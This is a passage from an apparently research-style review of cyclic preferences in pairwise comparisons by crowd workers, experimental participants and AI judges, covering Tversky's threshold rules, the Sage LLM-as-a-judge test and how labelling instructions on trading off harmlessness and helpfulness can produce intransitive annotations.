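Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, asked crowd workers to compare web pages for 12 queries with 12 pages each. They collected at least three workers' answers for every pair and combined them by a vote that gave more weight to accurate workers. They ran the task both with and without an option to call two pages equivalent.

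Without ties, 96% of triples were transitive. With ties, only 75% were. Their counts for the individual queries show where the difference comes from:

| Type of triple | No tie option | Tie option |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive | 2,543 | 1,972 |
| Cyclic | 97 | 11 |
| One tie that clashes with two preferences | – | 127 |
| Two ties that clash with one preference | – | 530 |
| **Total** | **2,640** | **2,640** |

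The tie option cut true cycles from 97 to 11 but added 657 triples in which a tie clashed with a preference. In the most common pattern, workers called A and B equivalent, and B and C equivalent, but preferred A to C. This pattern would arise if workers could not see small differences but could see two of them combined. If a tie only means "no information", the dataset with ties is cleaner.

Amidei suggests that the different chance baselines may explain why only the version without ties looked transitive. They explain only part of the difference, because after the correction for chance, the version without ties still scores 0.85 and the version with ties 0.51.

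#### Images

The highest rate, 12% of triples, comes from a study of map design. Bobák, Čmolík and Čadík (2024), in *From Top-Right to User-Right*, showed people two versions of a map that differed only in where the place names stood relative to their points. Each participant compared all pairs of eight positions on three maps. The average coefficient of consistence was 0.67, which for eight items corresponds to 6.6 cyclic triples out of 56.

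The rate would have been higher without screening. The researchers removed 27% of participants for inconsistent answers, using the number of cyclic triples as one of several signs of poor work. They sorted the remaining 225 people into three groups with similar preferences. Two groups had clear favourites and coefficients of 0.83 and 0.84, or about 6% cyclic triples. The third group, 91 people with no strong preference, had a coefficient of 0.44, or about 20% cyclic triples, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

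*Which tone-mapping operator is the best?* (2016) reports very high consistency among ten people who compared processed photographs, so comparing images does not always produce many cycles.

| Study | Whose judgements | Share of triples that are cyclic |
|---|---|---|
| Carterette and colleagues | Individual trained assessors, web pages | under 1% |
| Hui and Berberich, no ties | Pooled crowd workers, web pages | 3.7% |
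| Hui and Berberich, with ties | Pooled crowd workers, web pages | 0.4% |
| Bobák and colleagues | Individuals after screening, map images | about 12% |
| Guessing, no ties | – | 25% |
| Guessing, with ties | – | 7.4% |

These rates come from different tasks and levels of pooling, so they don't show that images cause more cycles than text. None of them covers AI responses, which may be harder to order than web pages because the overall quality of an answer is a broader criterion than relevance to a query.

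### The Sage study

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* by Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) reports the one prominent measurement of people comparing AI responses. They built the Sage test to measure the consistency of AI judges without human labels, then gave part of it to people for comparison.

Sage has 650 questions, drawn from an existing benchmark and from real conversations with chatbots, and each question has six answers. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six come from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so their quality is much more similar. A judge sees each of the 15 pairs of answers twice, once in each order, which makes 30 judgements per question, and may declare a tie in any of them.

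Feng and colleagues calculate two scores:

- *Intra-pair instability* is the share of pairs for which the two presentation orders give conflicting results.
- *Weak total order violation* is the smallest number of the 30 judgements that must change to reach an ordering, with ties allowed. The single reversal in the five-response example would count as two here, because the annotator would have preferred E to A in both orders.

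For the human baseline, 20 graduate students judged a sample of 50 questions. Their average violation score was 2.24 on the easy set and 6.52 on the hard set. Of the 13 AI judges, all models from 2025 or earlier, seven had lower violation scores than the students on the easy set and six did on the hard set.

#### What the human score measures

Feng and colleagues gave the two presentation orders of each pair to different students so that nobody could simply remember their earlier answer. A conflict between the two orders may therefore mean that one student was inconsistent, that the order influenced them, or that two students had different opinions. The score of 6.52 does not distinguish between these causes, and it measures neither individual cycles nor cycles in a majority vote, so it does not show that cycles are common in people's preferences.

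Conflicts within pairs also account for most of the score. Any ordering must give the same result for both presentation orders, so each conflicting pair requires at least one change, whether or not there is a cycle. The students' answers conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard pairs. With 15 pairs per question, these conflicts alone require about 2.2 changes per question on the easy set and 5.0 on the hard set. The rest of the score is the number of extra changes needed to make different pairs consistent with each other, after settling each conflict in whichever way keeps the total lowest.

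| Judge | Easy set: violation score | Hard set: violation score | Hard set: forced by conflicts within pairs | Hard set: remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.09 | 4.08 | 3.75 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 2.16 | 6.70 | 6.54 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.49 | 7.76 | 6.90 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.41 | 8.87 | 8.60 | 0.27 |
| **Graduate students** | **2.24** | **6.52** | **4.98** | **1.54** |

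The students' remainder is about 0.06 changes per question on the easy set and 1.54 on the hard set, where it is higher than that of any of the 13 AI judges. The hard-set result could reflect real cycles in people's preferences, or it could arise because several people with different tastes shared the comparisons for one question, whereas each AI judge made all of its own comparisons. The human sample is also much smaller.

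Feng and colleagues conclude that human annotation may not be a reliable gold standard. Their data do show that two qualified people often disagree about similar answers, but measuring how often one person's preferences are cyclic would require the same student to judge all the pairs for a question.

Such a study would be expensive, which may be why there are so few. The students took an average of 7.3 minutes per comparison on the easy set and 10.4 minutes on the hard set, so a single pass through all 15 pairs for one hard question would take one person more than two and a half hours. Feng and colleagues estimate that repeating the full test on the hard set with human experts would cost about $82,000.

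### Cycles among responses of similar quality

When researchers compare easy and difficult pairs, they find inconsistency concentrated among the difficult ones. The violation scores of both the students and the AI judges roughly tripled from Sage's easy set to its hard set. *Skywork-Reward-V2* says cycles commonly come from near ties between answers that differ in style but not in substance, as well as from subjective tasks and groups of annotators with conflicting preferences, but it gives no rates.

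The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. The chance of a cycle is 21% when neighbouring responses are half a point apart, about 13% when they are one point apart, and 3% when they are two points apart.

The model also predicts that the two directions of a cycle are equally likely, whatever the scores. Testing this takes more than a single pass through the data, because annotators must compare the same three responses repeatedly. If A→B→C→A turns up far more often than the reverse, small differences in quality cannot be the whole explanation.

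*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) directly measured how the closeness of a pair affects AI judges. Six small models compared school texts and student essays that people had already rated, and each model saw every pair in both orders. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text in both orders for 96% of the pairs that people had rated furthest apart, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. When the researchers counted a changed answer as a tie, they found practically no true cycles (0.0% for every model on both datasets). Nearly all violations of transitivity involved two ties and a preference, which was also the most common pattern among Hui and Berberich's crowd workers.

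*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that ties also caused most of the violations it observed in AI judges. Its headline rate of 15% for one Llama model is the share of sets of more than three responses that contain at least one violation, so it is not comparable with a rate per triple.

An average violation rate doesn't show how unevenly violations are spread across documents. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), AI judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. The average violation rate was between 0.8% and 4.1%, depending on the judge, but for one judge and criterion, two thirds of the documents had at least one violation.

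#### How much close pairs matter

Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency on close pairs does little damage. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a judgement changes the logarithm of its probability by the difference between the two scores. Reversing a pair with similar scores is therefore weak evidence of error, and many such reversals tend to cancel out. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B had violations in 27% of triples and GPT-5.4-nano in 11%, but the two models' final rankings matched the human ratings about equally well.

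Feng and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. Across their 13 models, those with higher violation scores tended to make more errors on questions with known answers, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Brocai and Becker also found that more violations went with lower ranking accuracy, but the correlation of −0.61 was not statistically significant with only 12 data points. Violations may therefore distinguish strong judges from weak ones but be too imprecise to choose between similar ones.

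How far the argument applies to preference training depends on where the responses come from. If they come from models of very different ability, most pairs differ widely in quality and cycles should be rare. But developers often sample several responses from the same model, as in Sage's hard set, and most of those pairs are close in quality. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more when the task is to separate responses of nearly equal quality.

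## Which decision rules guarantee an ordering

Some rules for combining several criteria can produce cycles even when the annotator has settled preferences and applies the rule without error. Whoever writes the instructions can check for this in advance. A rule guarantees an ordering if the annotator could apply it by scoring each response without looking at the other, then picking the one with the higher score.

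Choosing the response with the higher score guarantees an ordering because no set of scores can fit a cycle. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, notes that how people arrive at the scores makes no difference. A score may be a sum, a product or a gut feeling, as long as each response keeps the same score whatever it is compared with. The score may also depend on the prompt, since all the responses being compared answer the same prompt.

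Conversely, every ordering can be written as scores, so a rule that no scores can reproduce must, for some responses, lead to either a cycle or a tie that conflicts with a preference.

### Strict priority and weighted sums

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and an annotator judges three responses on harmlessness and helpfulness, each from 1 to 5:

- A = (5, 1), a polite refusal;
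- B = (4, 2), a general warning;
- C = (3, 3), a partial explanation of which products react.

Under strict priority, the more harmless response wins, and helpfulness only breaks exact ties. Alphabetical order works the same way, since the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. This ranks the responses A, B, C. The single score 10 × harmlessness + helpfulness reproduces the rule and gives them 51, 42 and 33. Helpfulness can never outweigh harmlessness in this score, because it varies by at most four points and one point of harmlessness is worth ten.

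A weighted sum gives each response a single score, so any fixed weights produce an ordering, though the weights determine which response wins. If harmlessness counts double, A, B and C score 11, 10 and 9. If helpfulness counts double, they score 7, 8 and 9, which reverses the ordering. With equal weights, all three score 6 and tie.

The guarantee no longer holds if the weights change between comparisons. Suppose the annotator counts harmlessness double when comparing A with C, because the difference in risk stands out, but counts helpfulness double for the other two pairs. Then A beats C by 11 to 9, B beats A by 8 to 7, and C beats B by 9 to 8, which is a cycle. An instruction to "balance harmlessness and helpfulness" allows this because it names the criteria but does not set their weights.

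### Threshold rules

Now suppose the instructions tell annotators to prefer the more harmless response unless the gap is one point or less, and in that case to prefer the more helpful one. The same three responses produce a cycle:

1. A against B: the harmlessness gap is 5 − 4 = 1, so helpfulness decides, and B wins by 2 to 1.
2. B against C: the harmlessness gap is 4 − 3 = 1, so helpfulness decides again, and C wins by 3 to 2.
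3. A against C: the harmlessness gap is 5 − 3 = 2, so harmlessness decides, and A wins.

B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. The loss of harmlessness from A to B, or from B to C, is too small to affect the choice, but the loss from A to C is large enough for A to win. More careful annotators would produce this cycle more reliably, and repeating the questions would only confirm it.

If a project used this rule to find the best response by elimination, the winner would depend on the order of the comparisons. If A and B were compared first, B would advance and lose to C. If B and C were compared first, C would advance and lose to A. If A and C were compared first, A would advance and lose to B.

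Tversky calls this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder and gives an example. A buyer plans to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089, then accepts power steering, a radio and other extras one at a time because each adds little to the price. The car now costs $2,593, but the buyer would rather have the simplest version than pay $504 for all the extras.

How often the rule causes cycles depends on how the criteria are related. There are 2,300 ways to choose three different pairs of scores on two five-point scales, and only 30 of them (1.3%) produce a cycle. A cycle requires three responses at consecutive levels of harmlessness, with helpfulness rising as harmlessness falls. But if each added point of helpfulness lowers harmlessness by a point, the possible score pairs are (5, 1), (4, 2), (3, 3), (2, 4) and (1, 5), and three of their ten triples are cyclic, a higher rate than random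 guessing would produce. Prompts about risky subjects may often resemble this case, because the details that make an answer useful can also make it dangerous.

### Counting the criteria won

Another natural instruction is to prefer whichever response is better on more of the criteria. Suppose three responses have these scores:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
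| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

1. A against B: A wins on accuracy, but B wins on clarity and tone, so B wins by two criteria to one.
2. B against C: B wins on clarity, but C wins on accuracy and tone, so C wins by two to one.
3. A against C: C wins on tone, but A wins on accuracy and clarity, so A wins by two to one.

Again B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. This is the Condorcet paradox within one annotator, with the majority taken over three criteria instead of three annotators.

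With only two criteria, the counting rule cannot produce a cycle. One response beats another only if it is at least as good on both criteria and better on at least one, and that relation is transitive. Ties, however, need not be transitive. If the responses' scores are A = (3, 2), B = (1, 3) and C = (2, 1), A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C on both criteria.

Three annotators who each used a weighted sum would produce a pooled cycle over the same three responses if one gave nearly all the weight to accuracy, another to clarity and the third to tone. Instructions that specify the weights remove this source of pooled cycles, but annotators can still disagree about how accurate or clear a response is.

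### Comparing responses one criterion at a time

The threshold and counting rules both start from the gap between two responses on each criterion, whereas a score combines all of one response's qualities before any comparison. Tversky analysed a general class of gap-based rules, in which A beats B if

φ₁(a₁ − b₁) + φ₂(a₂ − b₂) + … > 0.

Here a₁ and b₁ are the two responses' values on the first criterion, and the function φ₁ converts the gap into an advantage. Reversing a gap turns the advantage into an equal disadvantage. Tversky proved that, if these functions are continuous and increasing, the following holds:

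- With one criterion, the rule is always transitive.
- With two criteria, it is transitive only if both functions are the same, apart from a change of units.
- With three or more criteria, it is transitive only if every function is a straight line, so that doubling a gap always doubles the advantage. The rule is then just a weighted sum.

The threshold rule ignores small gaps in harmlessness, and the counting rule gives every lead the same weight, however large it is. The theorem also covers less extreme rules that take the size of every difference into account. Suppose an annotator feels that large gaps matter disproportionately and squares each one, so that a two-point lead counts as four and a one-point lead as one. In the table, A beats B by two points on accuracy and loses by one point each on clarity and tone. The total is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so A wins. By the same calculation, B beats C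 and C beats A.

This cycle runs in the opposite direction to the one from counting. Counting undervalues large gaps and squaring overvalues them, so neither guarantees an ordering. Adding the scores with equal weights produces a three-way tie. The theorem implies only that some possible responses would produce a cycle, not that every dataset will contain one.

People have good reasons to compare one criterion at a time. Tversky points out that it is easier to judge which of two job candidates is more intelligent than to judge the combined effect of intelligence and emotional stability. If one option is slightly better in every respect, comparing by criterion makes this obvious, while separate overall assessments might obscure it. Tversky also argues that people are more likely to form overall assessments when they see the options one after the other, and to compare the differences on each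 criterion when they go through the criteria one after the other. An annotation form that asks which response is more accurate, then which is clearer, and finally which is better overall may therefore encourage the kind of comparison that can produce cycles.

### Whether people use such rules unprompted

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used experimental evidence to argue that in many economic situations no utility function (a single score for each option) can represent people's preferences even approximately. But the participants compared each pair only once, so a cycle could have been a mistake. Tversky counted this experiment among several that had found no significant violation of transitivity, and set out to produce cycles too regular to be mistakes.

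#### Tversky's gambles

The first experiment used five gambles. Gamble a offered a 7/24 probability of winning $5.00. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but raised the probability by 1/24, ending with gamble e, which offered an 11/24 probability of winning $4.00. Participants saw the prizes as numbers but the probabilities only as slices of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the higher prize when comparing neighbours, but the better odds when comparing a with e.

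Eight of 18 Harvard students tended to choose this way in a preliminary session. These eight came back once a week for five weeks and compared every pair 20 times in total, with other gambles mixed in to make their earlier answers harder to remember. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, all in the predicted direction. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

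In an interview, one participant said they chose the higher prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because the difference was small, but the higher probability when comparing a and e, because the difference was big. Asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the participant didn't think so but wasn't sure.

The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the predicted pattern with the original set, six when Tversky doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he cut the steps in the prize to 10 cents.

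#### Tversky's college applicants

The second experiment is closer to annotation. Another 36 students chose which of two fictional applicants to admit to college, based on percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. The instructions told them that intellectual ability would naturally be the most important factor, that the other two had some value, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Like many instructions, these ranked the criteria without giving a rule for trading them off. The warning about reliability also gave students a reason to ignore score differences below some threshold.

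Tversky selected 15 students who had mostly followed the threshold pattern, estimated their thresholds, and constructed new applicants who differed by amounts above and below those thresholds. Each student compared every pair three times. In their majority choices, 30.7% of triples were cyclic. The threshold rule predicted 30.2%, and the best-fitting transitive model predicted 19.9%.

Both experiments used options designed to cause cycles and participants selected as likely to produce them. Tversky said the aim was to find out whether reliable cycles could occur, not whether preferences are transitive in general. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary annotators would use a threshold.

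### Stable cycles or changing orderings

Tversky counted an option as preferred if the participant chose it more than half the time. But as the moss example showed, people who switch between orderings can have cyclic majorities without ever having a cyclic preference. For any mixture of orderings, the three rates in a cycle add up to at most 2, so *Transitivity of preferences* tests Tversky's data against that limit. Tversky's first participant chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%, which adds up to 2.15. With only 20 answers per pair, chance could easily explain this participant's departures from the limit (p = 0.34). Six of the eight participants exceeded the limit in at least one cycle, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin.

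Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not selected for cyclic choices. They adjusted Tversky's prizes for inflation and added two new sets of gambles, one with equal expected values and one with prizes such as sandwiches and cinema rentals. Only one student significantly exceeded the limit in either cash set, and none did in the non-cash set. In simulations, the test detected 77% of randomly chosen violations, so low statistical power is not an obvious explanation for these results.

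#### Birnbaum's objections

Birnbaum objects that someone could pass this test without ever giving a transitive set of answers. Suppose a person compares A, B and C in 100 rounds, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A in 66 of them and the reverse in the other 34. The three rates are 0.66 each and add up to 1.98, just below the limit. To detect this, researchers have to look at the combination of answers in each round instead of the overall rates.

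The test also assumes that each answer is an independent draw from the same mixture of orderings. Birnbaum checked this with data from the 18 students. For 15 of them, rounds close together in time had more similar answers than rounds far apart, which suggests that preferences drift instead of changing at random with every choice. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, reject Birnbaum's later tests of independence because the tests have unknown error rates and their results do not replicate within the same participant.

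Regenwetter and colleagues, in a response reprinted in Guo's *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences* (2018), argue that Birnbaum's alternative is impractical. Five options allow 1,024 combinations of answers, so observing each combination an average of 25 times would take 256,000 choices, while their own test needs only 250 to observe each pair 25 times. Using three options would require fewer choices, but 75% of the possible combinations would then be transitive, so passing would be weak evidence of transitivity. They add that analysing rounds can make cyclic preferences look transitive if a person's preferences change one question before the researcher assumes a new round begins.

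#### How much the two sides agree on

The two sides disagree more about statistics than about Tversky's claim, since Birnbaum also finds very little evidence for it. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) gave 327 people gambles like Tversky's, but with prizes 100 times larger, and estimated that only about 1% had truly cyclic preferences.

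They also tested the threshold rule more directly. If people compare gambles one feature at a time, a feature both gambles share should not affect the choice, because the difference is zero. One gamble paid $4.25 or $3.25, and the other paid $7.25 or $1.25. When the chance of the larger prize was 5% in both, 95% of people preferred the first gamble. When it was 95% in both, only 7% did. Most people must have combined the probability with the prizes, which a threshold rule does not do. Birnbaum suspects any real cycles in Tversky's data came from the discs, because two slices of nearly equal size can look identical.

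Later work is more mixed. Guo compared 26 statistical models and found that models that permit cycles fitted best for all eight of Tversky's preselected participants, but for only seven of Regenwetter and colleagues' 18 students on each set of cash gambles. In a larger experiment, such models fitted best for 38 of 67 people in one session and 32 of 54 in another. These models permit cycles without requiring them, and Guo found little evidence against transitivity in significance tests. People may therefore compare gaps more often than they form cycles.

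*Identifying nontransitive preferences* uses response times, which can reveal a preference when choices alone cannot. It reports that two existing datasets contain some cyclic patterns that no combination of transitive preferences and noise can explain. So some stable cycles probably exist, but the evidence that they are common is weak. The studies in this dispute all used simple choices such as gambles, so none measures how often people use threshold rules to compare AI responses.

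### The case for a threshold

Even if few annotators use a threshold spontaneously, there is a reasonable argument for telling them to use one. Two people may rate the same response 4 and 5 for harmlessness, so a one-point gap between responses could be an accident, and it seems unwise to let it override a large difference in helpfulness. Tversky had some sympathy for this view. A threshold rule is an approximation that saves effort, and it may work very well unless someone designs the options to exploit it, as in the experiments.

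But unreliable scores justify giving a criterion less weight, not ignoring small gaps completely. Suppose half of the variation in harmlessness ratings is noise. If errors are normally distributed, as is usually assumed, an observed gap of one point implies a real gap of half a point on average, and an observed gap of two points implies a real gap of one. Halving the weight of harmlessness makes this same adjustment and still produces an ordering. The threshold rule instead ignores the one-point gap and lets the two-point gap decide the comparison. Its advantage is that annotators don't have to work out a trade-off.

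Instructions can keep much of this convenience by using fixed bands instead of gaps. For example, they could treat harmlessness scores of 4 and 5 as "safe" and lower scores as "unsafe", prefer safe responses to unsafe ones, and use helpfulness to decide within each band. A response's band then doesn't depend on what it is compared with. In the cleaning example, A and B are safe and C is not, so the ordering is B, A, C. Similarly, rules that count criteria can count how many each response passes against a fixed standard, instead of how many it wins against its rival. The drawback of bands is that small differences at the boundary can matter too much, so a nearly useless response scoring (4, 1) beats a very helpful one scoring (3, 5).

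### Whether an ordering misstates what people value

A more serious objection is that strict priority and fixed weights achieve transitivity by misrepresenting people's values. This is often true of strict priority. The rule prefers a refusal that scores 5 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness to an excellent answer that scores 4 and 5. Few people who say that harmlessness comes first mean that even a small gain in harmlessness outweighs any loss of helpfulness.

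A weighted sum can avoid this result. If harmlessness counts double, the excellent answer wins by 13 to 11. But the sum gives every point of harmlessness the same weight, so a drop from 5 to 4 counts as much as a drop from 2 to 1. Someone may well think that the first drop hardly matters, while the second makes a risky answer dangerous.

This objection applies only to constant weights. The instructions could make the five levels of harmlessness worth 0, 10, 15, 17 and 18 points, and then add the helpfulness score. A response would lose one point for dropping from level 5 to level 4 and ten for dropping from level 2 to level 1, and the totals would still give an ordering. The weights can also differ between prompts, so that harmlessness counts for more in a question about chemicals than in one about poetry.

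No scoring rule can express a preference in which the importance of a quality depends on which other response is on the screen. It is unclear whether people would defend such a preference. Most of Tversky's participants said that people are and should be transitive, and some found it hard to believe that their own choices were not. Yet when Tversky explained the threshold rule to a participant who had just blamed a cycle on a mistake, the participant called the rule a reasonable way to choose. People can approve of both the rule and transitivity without noticing that the two conflict.

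If a project keeps a cyclic rule, a reward model that gives each response a single score cannot fully learn it. Zhang and colleagues constructed cyclic preferences from an existing dataset, using criteria such as honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. A single-score reward model predicted only 50% to 63% of these preferences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

A scoring rule requires someone to decide how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth. Annotators who follow the rule then reveal little about how they would make that trade-off themselves.

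## Labelling instructions in practice and their effect on cycles

Published labelling instructions often list several criteria but don't explain how to trade them off. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT included guidance on trade-offs, but following it can lead even a careful annotator into a cycle. Researchers have tested several kinds of instruction on AI judges, with mixed results. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to different instructions and counted the cycles in their preferences.

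### OpenAI's exception for helpful responses

An excerpt in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* shows what OpenAI told the annotators who carried out its final evaluations. For most tasks, they were to treat truthfulness and harmlessness as more important than helpfulness, and so to rate the more truthful and harmless response higher. But they were to prefer the more helpful response if three conditions all held:

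- it was much more helpful than the other;
- it was only slightly less truthful or harmless;
- the task was not in a high-stakes domain, such as medical advice or loan applications.

The first two conditions are thresholds on the gap between two responses, so the rule doesn't guarantee an ordering. Suppose each response has a safety score, which combines truthfulness and harmlessness, and a helpfulness score, both from 1 to 5. An annotator takes "slightly" to mean one point and "much" to mean at least two. The responses are A = (5, 1), B = (4, 3) and C = (3, 5), with the safety score listed first.

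1. A against B: B is one point less safe and two points more helpful, so B wins.
2. B against C: C is one point less safe and two points more helpful, so C wins.
3. A against C: C is four points more helpful but two points less safe, so the exception doesn't apply and A wins.

An annotator who takes "slightly" to mean up to two points would rank these three responses C, B, A, without a cycle. But the same annotator would produce a cycle with A = (5, 1), B = (4, 2) and C = (3, 3). A beats B and B beats C, because the losing response's one extra point of helpfulness is not "much". C beats A, because C's two extra points are.

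Such cases are rare if all combinations of scores are equally likely. Of the 2,300 possible triples on two five-point scales, the narrow reading of "slightly" makes three cyclic and the wide reading makes 14, compared with 30 for the simpler threshold rule in the cleaning example. Under the wide reading, they are much more common if each additional point of helpfulness means one point less of safety. Among the five responses from (5, 1) to (1, 5), the wide reading makes four of the ten triples cyclic, while the narrow reading makes none.

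The condition about high stakes does not itself create cycles. It depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every response as long as the annotator classifies the prompt the same way each time. When the stakes are high, the exception does not apply and safety takes strict priority. However, the rule treats truthfulness and harmlessness as one quality, so annotators have to decide for themselves which matters more when one response is more truthful and the other more harmless.

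None of this would have shown up as a cycle in OpenAI's data, because the annotators rated or ranked the responses instead of choosing between separate pairs. An annotator rating or ranking A, B and C would have had to break the rule for at least one pair. Two careful annotators could have broken it for different pairs, which would have made the fault in the rule look like a disagreement between them.

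### Guidelines that leave the weights open

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) published a much fuller protocol in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Sixteen annotators, all with at least a master's degree, compared long research reports written by AI systems. The dataset has more than 5,000 queries with two reports each, and at least three annotators judged every pair.

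The guidelines define four criteria and list good and bad signs for each. Alignment means answering the question the user actually asked. Usefulness covers concrete facts and evidence, completeness covers the breadth and depth of the answer, and coherence covers organisation and internal consistency. Annotators had to read both reports in full before comparing them, then write one to three sentences explaining their choice. They were also warned not to reward length, formatting or the number of citations for their own sake.

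Lv and colleagues deliberately set no weights, because they wanted the data to capture how people trade the criteria off for different queries. They did, however, give annotators an order of priority as a tie-breaker for when the criteria disagree: alignment, usefulness, completeness, coherence. Annotators could apply this in two ways:

- *Whenever any criteria disagree.* The rule is then strict priority, which guarantees an ordering but leaves little of the overall judgement that the guidelines also ask for.
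- *Only when the two reports seem about equally good overall.* The rule then has a threshold. Suppose three reports make overall impressions of 9, 8 and 7 out of 10 and score 3, 4 and 5 for alignment. If a one-point difference in overall impression counts as too close to call, the second report beats the first and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third.

The data can't show how annotators interpreted the instructions or whether their interpretation led to cycles, because a cycle needs at least three preference reports on the same query.

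Annotators also could not declare a tie. In pilot studies, Lv and colleagues found that when ties were allowed, they clustered on borderline pairs, which became the noisiest part of the data, so they relied on the majority vote to settle close cases. Majority voting reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a cycle that most annotators share, and it can create cycles itself.

#### What calibration measures

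Before starting work, each annotator judged 20 practice pairs for which the researchers had agreed on "gold" labels after long discussion. Annotators needed to match at least 80% of these labels and then discuss their answers with the lead annotator. Gold pairs also made up 5% of every later batch, and the project paused and retrained anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 80%.

Requiring annotators to match the researchers on at least 16 of 20 labels keeps out people who guess, since someone choosing at random has only a 0.6% chance of passing. It is less good at separating adequate annotators from slightly weaker ones. An annotator with a long-run agreement rate of 75% would still pass in 41% of attempts, and one with a rate of 80% would fail in 37%.

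The pass mark also allows many cycles. If an annotator's true accuracy is 80% and the errors are independent, 16% of triples will be cyclic, by the error calculation for random mistakes. A more fundamental problem is that agreement doesn't imply transitivity. Two annotators who follow OpenAI's exception with the same thresholds will agree on all three comparisons in the example above, and both will produce the cycle. Annotators can also disagree about every pair without producing a cycle, if their rankings are opposite. Clearer definitions of "slightly" and "much" would therefore raise agreement while making the cycle appear more consistently.

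### Criteria that protocols leave unstated

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, observe that annotation protocols tend to underspecify the criteria for judging responses, especially when the annotators are subject experts. Project leaders often feel that it isn't their place to tell experts what to consider, and they expect a reward model to learn the criteria from the experts' choices. This observation comes from the paper's discussion, not a survey, so it doesn't show what share of projects work this way.

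*Skywork-Reward-V2* used a stricter protocol, in which annotators followed a list of desired attributes and guidelines for each sample. In most projects, according to the paper, annotators give their own preferences. Using the same list for every response to a prompt removes one reason for judgements to shift, but the list guarantees an ordering of the responses only if it also specifies how to combine the attributes.

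The instructions for AI judges have similar gaps. The standard prompt in Feng and colleagues' Sage test lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but gives no weights. Judges for AlpacaEval, a popular automated benchmark, must identify the response that is best "from a human perspective", and their prompt lists only quality and relevance as criteria.

When instructions don't specify trade-offs, annotators have to make their own. Hou and colleagues estimated these trade-offs in two collections of answers to scientific questions. In ResearchQA, with 169 usable comparisons, an increase of one standard deviation in a response's relative length raised its chance of winning by 21.4 percentage points. In SciArena, with 12,249 comparisons, the same increase lowered it by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Annotators in both collections preferred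 a wider variety of sources but fewer citations overall.

These figures are correlations, and the two projects differed in their annotators, responses and procedures, so we can't attribute the contrast in length to instructions alone. But the contrast suggests that a reward model trained on unstated criteria will learn trade-offs specific to one project. If annotators within a project differ as much as the two projects did, pooling their judgements could also produce cycles. Hou and colleagues recommend giving annotators clear rubrics for judging citations and tools for checking the sources, though they did not test whether either improves the data.

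### A fixed rubric in the Sage test

Experiments on instructions mostly use AI judges, which can make thousands of comparisons for a few dollars. Feng and colleagues suspected that AI judges change their criteria depending on which two answers they see, and called this "situational preference". To test the idea, they had a judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers.

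This reduced intra-pair instability, the share of pairs for which the two presentation orders give conflicting results, by 16.1%. It reduced the ordering violation score, the number of judgements that must change to reach an ordering, by 11.0%. Feng and colleagues conclude that explicit rubrics substantially reduce situational preference.

The two percentages don't show that the rubric reduced cycles, and they suggest the opposite. Each conflicting pair adds at least one to the violation score. On Sage's hard set, these conflicts accounted for 89% or more of the score for all 13 judges in the main comparison. Take a typical judge with a score of 6.0, of which 5.5 comes from conflicts within pairs and 0.5 from contradictions between different pairs:

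| | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Violation score | 6.00 | 5.34 (11.0% lower) |
| Forced by conflicts within pairs | 5.50 | 4.61 (16.1% lower) |
| Remainder | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The remainder rises by almost half. It would have fallen only if conflicts within pairs had made up less than about 68% of the score, and they made up at least that much for every judge in the main comparison. This is an estimate from two published percentages, not a direct count, but it shows that the headline improvement came from more stable answers to individual pairs.

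More stable answers can expose a hidden contradiction. Suppose a judge prefers A to B and B to C in both presentation orders, but its choice between A and C depends on which comes first. Changing one of the six judgements would produce a consistent ordering. If a rubric then leads the judge to prefer C to A in both orders, that pair becomes consistent, but the three pairs form a cycle that takes two changes to remove.

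Feng and colleagues did not compare the fixed rubric with one that the judge rewrote for every pair, so the benefit may have come from writing any rubric at all rather than from keeping it fixed. The judge also chose its own criteria, and fixing them can make judgements more stable without bringing them closer to what users want.

#### Rewording and explanations

Feng and colleagues reworded the instructions for one small model, Qwen3-4B, in two ways and found no material change in its consistency. Both versions still listed criteria without weights, so the test provides little evidence about instructions that contain a definite rule.

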